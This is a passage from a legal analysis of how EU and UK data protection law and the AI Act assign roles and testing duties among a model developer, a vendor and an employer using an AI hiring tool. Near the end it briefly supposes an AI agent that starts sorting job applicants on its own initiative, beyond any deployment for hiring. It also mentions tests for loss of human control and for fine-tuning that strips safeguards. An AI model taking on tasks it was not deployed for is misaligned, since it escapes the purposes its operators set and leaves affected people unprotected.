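The ICO's initial view was that the developer of a closed model and the company that uses it are likely to be joint controllers. The developer has already chosen the training data, design, safeguards and form of access, which partly determine how the model will process data later. A company that can neither understand nor change these choices may lack real control over the processing, even though contracts often name it as the sole controller. The ICO also said that the developer could be a processor if its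 customer can influence both the purposes and means of processing, which might require the developer to give the customer enough information to check compliance. The developer could also have no role if it has merely produced something that others decide to use.

The ICO received 16 responses, five of them from the technology sector. Seven respondents used its survey, and five of those agreed with its analysis. Developers accepted that they were controllers while building a model, but generally not when customers used it. They argued that they had too little influence at that stage to be controllers and were instead processors. Some accepted that joint control was possible in certain cases, but said customers usually had entirely separate purposes, so a developer that was a controller at all would be a separate one. An industry body feared that the stronger party would push its duties onto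 the weaker one. One technology company said joint control caused confusion and preferred contracts with defined roles and liabilities.

The ICO kept its position, replying that joint controllers need not share every duty equally and that no contract can override the facts. It also asked what information the developer gives its customer and how much control it leaves the customer, and wrote that joint control is more likely where the two have shared objectives or influence during use. This is more conditional than its original statement, and a developer that sells access on standard terms could reasonably argue that it does not meet the condition.

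Under the CJEU's test, the ICO's argument is stronger on the means of processing than on its purposes. D's design choices affect how the tool ranks people, but D made them before E had a vacancy, and E's ignorance of them does not show that D helped decide why E ranks applicants. D's interest in being paid for each query does not distinguish it from the electricity company in Bobek's example. IMY is also more cautious than the ICO about treating suppliers as controllers. In its view, providing a service, a technical environment or infrastructure is not enough, and a supplier that only makes another company's application available through an app store normally has no role in the customer's processing. However, IMY was examining suppliers like V and did not rule on the developers of base models.

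On this view, supplying a system does not by itself create joint control. That seems right for an ordinary sale, but it is less certain when the supplier stays involved, and the supplier's terms of service may then matter more than the model's architecture. In *Russmedia*, the rights that the operator had reserved in its terms of use counted against it. If D keeps applications for research, or decides for its own commercial reasons how long to store them, D will find it harder to claim that it only follows instructions.

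The authorities classify the means of processing differently. IMY follows the EDPB in treating the choice of hardware and software as non-essential, but the English version of the CNIL's guidance lists hardware, software and their security among the essential means, which only a controller may decide. Read literally, that list would make a vendor that chose the model for its customer look more like a controller.

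AI agents complicate these roles further. In January 2026 the ICO listed uncertainty about who is a controller and who is a processor as one of the data protection risks of agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that in October the ICO asked companies for evidence on six themes, including accountability. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

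### Reusing customers' inputs

Each application that E submits could also help D or V improve its product. Some respondents told the ICO that a developer remains a processor when it uses data this way, because its customers benefit from the improvement. The ICO rejected this argument because a developer that processes data for its own purposes is a controller, even if its clients benefit too. The guidance is clearest on this principle, which IMY's help-desk example and Fylgia's advice on contracts also follow.

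If D has been handling the applications as E's processor, the ICO would not let D train on them unless E agrees to pass them on and the two act as separate controllers. Under EU law, E might control that disclosure jointly with D, as the clothes shop did with Facebook, but E would not normally control the later training.

Being a controller does not make the reuse lawful. In December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that AI agents or similar tools would have extracted from users' accounts. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion and incompatible with the GDPR. People who write to someone who uses an agent probably do not know that the agent can read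 their messages. The applicant in the hiring example is in a similar position, because the applicant sent a CV to E and may never have heard of D.

The table applies these positions to the example. "None" means no role in that operation, assuming that the model itself contains no personal data.

| Operation | Developer D | Vendor V | Employer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | Controller | None | None |
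| Training the base model | Controller | None | None |
| Fine-tuning for V's own product | None if V trains on its own computers; probably processor if V uses D's service, but possibly joint controller | Controller | None, unless it supplies data or helps decide |
| Fine-tuning ordered by E | As above | Normally processor; joint controller if it decides purposes and means with E | Controller, alone or jointly |
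| Ranking E's applicants | None if others run the model; disputed between processor and joint controller if D runs it | Processor if it runs the tool for E; none if it handles no applications | Controller |
| Reusing applications to improve a product | Controller if D reuses them | Controller if V reuses them | Controller for passing them on, possibly jointly; normally none for the later training |

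### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

Models can store details about people from their training data and sometimes reproduce them. Fine-tuners and deployers might then process those details just by running the model, although they had no part in collecting them. If the developer broke the law when it trained the model, fine-tuners and deployers need to know whether they may still use it.

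The EDPB addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The answer depends first on whether the model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, taking into account every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB does not accept a developer's claim of anonymity as sufficient on its own.

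If D made the model truly anonymous before supplying it, the GDPR does not apply to the operation of the model itself, and the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to the CVs that E enters. If the model does contain personal data, a separate controller that deploys it must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB's criteria include the source of the training data and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough where use of the model poses greater risks to people. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems that process personal data to declare that those systems comply with data protection law. In the EDPB's view, authorities may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

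The opinion therefore neither generally bans nor generally permits using unlawfully trained models. For a hiring tool, E could ask V which model it uses, obtain whatever D discloses about its data sources, and search for decisions against D, though it could not inspect the training data. Even a careful check may miss a failure that D has concealed, but E would have little excuse for missing one that a regulator has already published. E can also lose the tool through no fault of its own, because an authority may order D to delete an unlawfully trained model if lesser measures would not be enough.

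When a developer breaches data protection law in training a model and then uses the model itself, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asks whether training and use serve separate purposes and how far the breach affects the later processing. Authorities decide both questions case by case.

### The joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act

The joint guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB do not appear to have been published by early December 2026, even as a draft. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*, reported that the EU institutions' data protection chief expected them early in 2026. In their opinion on the Digital Omnibus, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, then promised them for later that year. Pliauškaitė's survey of EU digital policy in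 November, published on 3 December, does not mention them.

Most of what is known about the guidelines comes from Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, who described the plans at a conference in Dublin. According to Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, the guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may let a company combine the GDPR's data protection impact assessment with the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment in one document. Accountability could include the division of roles, but Pažereckaitė's published remarks do not cover how the guidelines will match controllers and processors with providers and deployers. IAPP reported that Valakche of Microsoft wants regulators to clarify what a provider further up the chain owes a deployer, but the two bodies have not yet given companies a joint answer.

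## When changing an AI system makes a company its legal provider

In the hiring example, V is the provider of the ranking tool because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, that legal status could pass to employer E if E changed the tool, even though E has never sold software. The Act has no such rule for companies that change a general-purpose model, so the European Commission wrote a different one in guidelines.

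Article 25 will affect hiring tools once the high-risk rules apply to them in December 2027. The model rule already applies, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

### Three triggers

The European Commission's online guide to the Act includes the amended text on its page *Article 25*. The text applies to distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party.

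A company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, even if it changes nothing else. A staffing agency that licensed V's tool and offered it to clients under the agency's brand would therefore become the tool's provider. The agency and V could agree by contract to leave the provider's obligations with V, but Article 25 expressly allows for such an agreement only for rebranding.

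A company also becomes the provider if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Before marketing a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. As Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

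Finally, a company becomes the provider if it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk, even if it makes no technical change to the system. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat assistant and writes software that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a fixed prompt. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Using the assistant this way makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool.

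All three triggers apply to AI systems, but in the hiring example D supplies a model. If V builds its tool directly on D's model and sells it under its own name, V is the provider under the ordinary definition and takes over no duties from D. If V instead builds the tool on D's finished chat assistant, which is a system, V becomes the provider by changing the assistant's purpose. V has the same duties either way, but D's duties differ. As Article 25 is worded, only the provider of an earlier system must give the new provider the help described below. A model's provider must give its customers documentation under the Act's chapter on models, and must make a written agreement with V about further assistance.

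When AI serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, the product's manufacturer can be the AI's legal provider without having changed anything. This happens if the AI goes on the market together with the product under the manufacturer's name, or if someone puts it into service under that name later.

### What the new provider takes on and what the old one still owes

A new provider takes on all of a provider's obligations, not just those connected with its change. For E, this would mean managing risks, checking data quality, writing technical documentation, keeping records and arranging human oversight. E would also have to meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, carry out the conformity assessment, and enter the system in an EU database. These duties would cover the whole tool, including parts that V built and E has never seen.

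V, meanwhile, ceases to be the provider of "that specific AI system". This presumably means the version that E changed, so that V remains the provider of the tool it supplies to everyone else. V must cooperate closely with E and give it the information, technical access and other help that E needs to comply, especially for the conformity assessment. In July 2026 legislators added a list of what this includes where relevant:

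- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The list makes it harder for V to meet its duty to cooperate by sending E only general product information. But V owes only the access that E can reasonably expect, and Article 25 preserves V's intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. V might rely on that protection to withhold its fine-tuning examples, where E would first want to look for the source of an age bias. Schnurr notes that the extent of the help and the procedure for getting it have yet to be settled.

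According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. V could therefore stop being the legal provider of E's version and find out only when E asks for documents. It is also unclear whether V must watch for such changes. A provider that serves many customers through an online interface may be unable to monitor what they all do.

### Ruling out high-risk use in advance

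The first provider does not have to cooperate by giving help or documentation if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". As worded, this exception suits the maker of a general assistant or another system that is not yet high-risk. It does not fit V, because V's tool was high-risk from the beginning and so could not be changed into a high-risk system.

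The sentence that creates the exit is awkwardly drafted, because it makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the part that ends the first provider's status. Read literally, a company that had forbidden high-risk changes would remain a provider of the changed system alongside the new provider, so its warning would leave it worse off. But the same sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and to hand over documentation, so the better reading is that the exit removes only those duties.

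Schnurr also finds it unclear where a provider must state the restriction and whether it must build in technical safeguards to enforce it. The requirement of a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers has no matching exemption for a company that has forbidden high-risk changes. Such a company may therefore still owe help as a supplier if a customer builds its system into a high-risk one.

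A restriction can also determine whether a system counts as high-risk from the start. That depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain how to read those documents. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The system is then high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not prevent this if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for human resources and recruitment,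 and that the draft may set a demanding standard for them.

Suppose D sells a general assistant and E turns it into a tool for ranking applicants. Under the draft, if D's marketing didn't rule out hiring, D is the provider of a high-risk system and E is only its deployer. If D clearly and consistently excluded hiring, D's assistant is not high-risk, E becomes the provider, and D can refuse to help. D's wording therefore determines which company bears nearly the whole burden. This is defensible if E read the warning and went ahead anyway. But E would then have to prove the safety of a system it cannot inspect, and would probably fail, so in practice the exclusion acts more like a ban on building the tool.

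### Routine changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr tests the rules on a retailer that buys a screening tool, which the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in its assessment, Schnurr thinks they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The case is harder to decide in several variants where the HR department or the vendor changes only one thing.

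**Routine retraining.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the tool's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on how far results may move, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. Under the Act, this also applies to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. If the vendor did not plan for retraining, whether it is a substantial modification depends on whether the shift affects compliance. The retailer can find that out only by testing the tool on different groups, which may amount to a good part of a provider's work.

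**Changed scoring weights.** The department adjusts how much each criterion counts and lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor supplied. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change. A vendor can be expected to foresee that customers will use the controls it supplies, so it should remain the provider if the settings stay within the range it assessed. It is harder to decide who the provider is when a control accepts any value but the vendor tested only the default.

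**A swapped base model.** The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Because the vendor made the change, it remains the provider whether or not the modification is substantial, but it must repeat the conformity assessment if it is. Accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a significant effect on it suggests a substantial modification, unless the original assessment covered upgrades of this kind. An improvement in average accuracy would not rule this out, because the new model could still be less accurate for older applicants.

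**More kinds of job.** The retailer starts using the tool for all its vacancies, without new data or features. E did much the same when it used V's tool, designed with office jobs in mind, to fill a warehouse shift. In Schnurr's view, moving from one use on the Act's list to another, such as from hiring to promotion, can be assumed to be substantial, but expansion within a single listed use is ambiguous. The definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so instructions that limit the tool to office jobs would support the argument that warehouse hiring is a new purpose, while instructions that merely mention "recruitment" would not.

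In each variant, much depends on what the vendor included in its first assessment, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. Assessing a wide range of settings and updates takes more work at the beginning but keeps customers from becoming providers by accident. If the vendor assesses only the default configuration, any customer that departs from it may have to do the remaining assessment itself.

The assessment also covers one system at a time. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and passes the scores to other systems, including one that monitors patients for deterioration afterwards. The scoring system's vendor updates it under a plan declared in advance, and the update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The monitoring system may then work less well, because its vendor validated it on the old scores. Quite possibly no one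 has made a substantial modification, and no one has to reassess the combination.

### Office staff and a general assistant

In another case, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

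The Commission's draft guidelines partly clarify which tasks are high-risk. *Employment Spotlight* (2026), from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises their hiring examples. A tool that scores or ranks candidates is high-risk when its output is the main input to the decision, but a system that only organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. Human involvement does not by itself change the classification. By these standards, summarising a single CV looks like preparation for a recruiter's own judgement. Systematically comparing several candidates is much closer to evaluating them, even if a recruiter makes the final ranking.

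Whether the company has modified the intended purpose is a separate question. The provider defines that purpose in its documents, and a recruiter does not change them by typing a request. The Act also calls some foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which suggests that not every unintended use creates a new provider. Yet Article 25 includes deployers among those who can modify a purpose, so they must be able to do it through the way they use a system. A sensible test would be whether the organisation decided on the new use. By that test, the HR department has adopted the assistant as a hiring tool if it gives recruiters a standard prompt for comparing applicants, but not if one recruiter simply tries a comparison. Article 25 does not set out this test, and a practice can spread through an office without anybody deciding on it.

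Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The companies that gave support or input to the series, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, have an interest in a high threshold. The warning is still reasonable here, because a firm whose staff occasionally use a general assistant to summarise CVs could not realistically carry out a conformity assessment of it.

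The trigger fits AI agents even less well. An agent with access to a company's files and email might start sorting job applicants as a step towards a broader goal, although nobody deployed it for hiring. For this trigger, Article 25 requires a person or organisation to have changed the system's purpose, but here the new purpose emerged from the system's own behaviour.

Article 96 of the Act, as reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification. In its May 2026 draft on classification, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain that would explain the three triggers in more detail. These do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Schnurr suggests that such guidance include lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial.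 The paper also raises the idea of a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, since a company could otherwise transform a system in steps that each look like maintenance.

### The one-third rule for models

Besides building a system, V fine-tunes D's model, which may also make V the provider of a new general-purpose model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible after such a change. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), fine-tuning may turn a model into a new one, but no article specifies when that has happened.

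Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the original model's *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training.

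For many large language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Suppose D trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training used 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.1 × 10^24. If V fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens, it uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which is one five-thousandth of the threshold.

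The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. V would therefore become a model provider only if it trained on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the number D used. If a job application is about 1,000 tokens long, V's 1 billion tokens represent a million applications, and it would need more than 5 billion applications to reach the threshold.

V may not know how much compute D used. If D has not disclosed the figure and V cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a *systemic-risk model*, the Act's top tier, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. A model is presumed to be in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For other models, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations. The Commission generally regards a model that produces language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations.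 The table converts each threshold into tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| What V knows about the original model | Threshold in operations | Fine-tuning tokens needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute was 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 7.9 trillion |

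V's threshold can therefore fall by a factor of more than sixty if D does not disclose its numbers. V's billion tokens remain far below even the lowest threshold, but a company that adapts a model to a new language on 100 billion tokens could become a provider simply because the developer withheld its numbers.

A company whose changes make it a provider is responsible only for those changes. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. *General-purpose AI models*, from the law firm CMS, describes this as complementing the original provider's documentation. If the company is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

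The modifier has more duties if the original was a systemic-risk model. The guidelines presume that the modified model is one too, so the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The stated reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change those risks.

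A company can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market, a customer that builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. Because the customer has not modified the model, the guidelines do not limit its duties to a modification.

### Below the threshold

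The European Commission does not expect the rule to apply to many companies. In its published answers to common questions, it writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the high threshold excludes most fine-tuning. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which is primarily forward-looking.

Compute measures the size of a modification better than its effect. A few thousand badly chosen examples could teach V's tool to mark down older applicants, but training on them would barely affect the calculation. The guidelines acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and they call the one-third criterion indicative. The Commission could therefore decide that a modification below the threshold is significant, or that one above it is not. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission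 will base its enforcement on them, so a company whose modification is as small as V's has little reason to expect enforcement action. Critics have proposed other thresholds, which are better judged together with the wider question of how to divide safety duties.

The high threshold also means that nobody is clearly required to update the documentation when an unrelated company makes a change below it. A model's provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life, which under the guidelines includes everything the provider does to the model after the main training run, or has others do on its behalf. Changes by an unrelated company fall under the one-third rule instead. Below a third, that company is not a provider and has no duty to document the modified model. The original developer's duty does not clearly extend to changes that it did not make and may not know about.

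V has no duty to write technical documentation for its whole tool until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. After that, the gap will do limited harm for V's own product. The gap is more serious if the fine-tuner and the system builder are different companies. Suppose a fourth company, F, fine-tunes D's published model on personnel files and offers the result to anyone who wants to build HR software, and V builds its tool on F's version. D's documentation does not describe F's version, and F has no duty under the model rules to describe it either. If V's tool is high-risk, V and F must agree in writing on the information that F will supply. The Act does not require such an agreement when a customer uses F's model for something that is not high-risk.

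The position may be different if V fine-tunes through D's own service, where D keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines leaves open which company has modified the model, but suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If D is treated as having modified the model, the fine-tuned version is part of D's original model, and D must keep its documentation up to date. The UK data protection regulator considers D most likely to be V's processor for the same operation. D could therefore be processing the applications on V's behalf while remaining solely responsible for the model it trains on them.

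### Handing over responsibility and sharing it

Article 25 and joint control assign responsibility differently. Under Article 25, if E substantially modifies V's tool, E replaces V as its provider, and V is left with a duty to help. Under the EU Court of Justice's case law on joint control, E's involvement would not by itself end V's responsibility. Both would be controllers of any operation whose purposes and means they had determined together, though a court could find one more responsible than the other.

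Suppose E retrains the tool on its own applications, the retraining amounts to a substantial modification, and the tool then rejects older applicants at a higher rate. Tests show that part of the bias was in V's original version and part came from E's data. As the provider, E must bring the whole tool into compliance, including the part that V got wrong. V must disclose known failure modes, but that doesn't help E if V never noticed this one. A rule modelled on joint control would keep V answerable for its fine-tuning and E for its retraining. Someone would also have to work out which part of the bias came from where, which is often difficult in a trained model.

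The handover benefits oversight because a market surveillance authority knows which company to address, and one company is in charge of assessing the whole system. These benefits depend on everyone knowing that the handover took place. In the retraining and office-assistant cases, V might believe that E had become the provider while E believed that V still was, and each would have a reasonable argument.

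The rule for models is closer to joint control than the rule for systems is. When a modifier crosses the one-third threshold, the original developer remains the provider of its own model, and for models without systemic risk the modifier is responsible only for its changes. The *Fashion ID* judgment similarly limited the clothes shop's responsibility to the operations it had helped to determine. But the shop became jointly responsible by embedding a single button, whereas V could fine-tune D's model on a million job applications without becoming a model provider, because that would take only one five-thousandth of the compute required.

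## Who must test what

V's fine-tuning does not make V a model provider, so the AI Act's rules for models do not require V to check how fine-tuning changed the model. Whether anyone must check depends on the kind of test. A company can test the base model for dangerous abilities, the fine-tuned model for changes, the finished tool for errors, or the tool for poor results at a particular employer, and a tool that passes one of these tests can fail another.

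The table sets out the position for the hiring example.

| What the test examines | Who can run it | Who must run it under the AI Act | What the tester needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of the base model | D, and outside evaluators to whom D gives access | D, if its model is in the systemic-risk tier | Knowledge of how customers use the model |
| The model after fine-tuning | V, and also D if V uses D's service | No company clearly, unless V changes a systemic-risk model enough to become its provider | D's test results and, ideally, its test questions |
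| The finished tool in its intended use | V | V, from December 2027 | The model's known limits and weak points |
| Results in the employer's own setting | E | No company expressly, though E must monitor the tool | V's instructions and its results for different groups |

### Dangerous capabilities of the base model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

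This duty may not apply to D, whose training run in the earlier calculation stayed below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Unless the Commission puts the model in the top tier for other reasons, D must document how it tested the model and what it found, but the Act does not list any tests D must run. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), D does not even have to document this if it releases such a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information.

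For systemic-risk models, the details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies may follow the code or show in another way that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies that sign must always examine four risks:

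- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers;
- loss of human control over the model.

The tests have to bring out the model's full abilities. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out those abilities as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it tools like those it will have in finished products. They also need a version with as few safeguards as possible, because safeguards can block answers the model is able to give. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of these evaluations and generally requires outside evaluators. But outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week with a model before its release, or no access at all.

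Age bias is a marginal concern in these tests. The code lists discrimination among the risks a company should consider, and biased behaviour among the possible sources of risk. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. D could reasonably conclude that a mild preference for younger applicants is not a systemic risk, since much weaker models can have the same preference. So even a developer in the top tier might never test for the fault that harmed the applicant.

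### The model after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights that D tested. V's examples are meant to teach the model to rank applications, but training on them can also affect unrelated behaviour, such as how readily the model refuses an improper request.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats further training as a possible reason to doubt earlier results. If further training materially changes what a model can do or tends to do, the signatory must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full new risk assessment before offering the changed model. Signatories must also test whether their safeguards withstand fine-tuning meant to remove them. Because that test shows what a determined attacker could achieve, it doesn't show how the model behaves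 after V has trained it on job applications without intending to weaken its safeguards.

The size of the change depends on the model, the data and the training settings, so V cannot work it out from D's results. V has to test D's original model and its own version on the same requests and compare the answers. Suppose V writes 500 requests that a hiring tool should refuse, such as guessing from a gap in someone's CV whether they have been ill. If the original refuses 480 of them and V's version refuses 410, the refusal rate has dropped from 96% to 82%. D's figure, though correct for the model D tested, would mislead anyone who relied on it to judge V's version.

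V can make this comparison even with a closed model, because it needs only the model's answers, not its weights. V would save a good deal of work if D shared its test questions and results. However, signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Otherwise, V depends on the documentation D must give companies building on its model, and on whatever the contract adds.

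No rule clearly obliges V to compare the two versions. The tests V must run on its finished tool should reveal changes that affect the ranking, and V must also evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. F, which fine-tunes D's model and sells the result to makers of HR software, has no finished tool to test. The Act does not require F to test the model either, as long as its change stays below the one-third threshold. Each of F's customers would have to find the same fault separately, by testing its own product.

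### The finished tool in its intended use

V's testing duties are much more definite. Under the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, V must test the tool before marketing it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the tool's intended purpose. V must also check its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and ensure that the data sufficiently represent the people on whom employers will use the tool. The instructions to E must state how accurate the tool is and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

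The Act does not set a pass mark for bias. V might decide that applicants over fifty must reach the shortlist score at least 80% as often as equally qualified younger applicants. To test this, it could take 2,000 real applications, copy each one, and change only the graduation date and other signs of age in the copy. Any consistent difference between the two versions' scores must then come from the tool, since the qualifications are identical. V could test for sex bias by changing names and other details that suggest the applicant's sex.

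V does not need D's training data for either test. Schnurr accepts that a provider can in principle test a finished system's performance independently, and sees information from suppliers mainly as a way to find causes and weak points that testing might miss. For example, if older applicants score lower, V will want to know whether the pattern was already in D's model. Schnurr therefore proposes that suppliers explain how their component's performance varies, what could make it worse, and what bias checks they have run on their data. Schnurr offers these proposals for discussion, and suppliers may consider some of the information too sensitive to share.

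V also carries out its own conformity assessment, because hiring tools need only an internal check by the provider, although the Commission has the power to change this. A vendor could therefore pick a lenient measure of bias and meet its own threshold, and nobody outside the company would have to approve that choice before the first sale.

### Results at the employer

A system that works well in one setting may fail in another, even when nobody changes it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic let its Claude model run a small vending business. After Anthropic improved the models and the oversight, the business did much better in the company's own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Two offices are a very small sample, and a ranking tool has far less freedom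 than an agent that buys and sells. Still, Anthropic could not have learned from its own offices what would happen at the newspaper.

Only E can test the ranking tool on E's applicants, but the Act does not expressly require it to. E must follow V's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works. If E controls the data that go into the tool, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. E must stop using the tool if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk covered by the Act, even when used as instructed. A careful employer could hardly do all this without looking at the tool's results, but one that reads a few rankings each month and notices nothing odd might also claim to have monitored the tool.

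Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain lending and insurance systems, but not most private employers. The deployer must describe the people affected, the risks and the planned safeguards, but need not measure how the system performs.

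An employer that does want to test the tool may have too few applicants to detect bias. Suppose 200 people apply to E, 60 of them over fifty. The tool shortlists 3 of those 60 (5%) and 14 of the other 140 (10%). If both groups were equally qualified and the tool took no account of age, chance would produce a result at least this bad for the older group about one time in five, so E cannot tell from these figures whether the tool is biased. If ten employers each had these results, their combined totals would be 30 out of 600 and 140 out of 1,400, and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand.

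V could add up the figures from all its customers. V must monitor the tool after selling it, and the Act allows for deployers to supply the data. But E must inform V only "where relevant", and it is unclear whether this includes shortlisting rates by age. Many employers may not record their applicants' ages.

### Four systems in one hospital

The hospital in Schnurr's example, where better risk scores can disrupt patient monitoring, uses four separately assessed AI systems from different vendors. The first scores the risk of dying within 30 days or having major complications. The second suggests anaesthetic doses, which are more cautious for patients the first rates as high-risk. The third, on the ward, raises the alarm early for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, so that staff do not get used to ignoring false alarms. The fourth uses the third system's estimates to help decide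 who needs an intensive care bed and who can go home.

Improving one system can cause harm in another. Suppose the hospital counts a risk above 10% as high, and the first system gives a fairly fit 80-year-old a risk of 12%. Its vendor then updates it with data from more recent patients, and the same person scores 8%. The new score may well be more accurate, but the ward system now treats the patient as low-risk and waits for a larger change in vital signs before it raises the alarm. The ward system's vendor tested that setting on people whom the old scores rated as low-risk, few of whom may have been 80. The alarm could therefore come too late, and the system that plans beds would work from the same poor estimate. These numbers are invented, and Schnurr's case is also a constructed example, in which the third system "may degrade".

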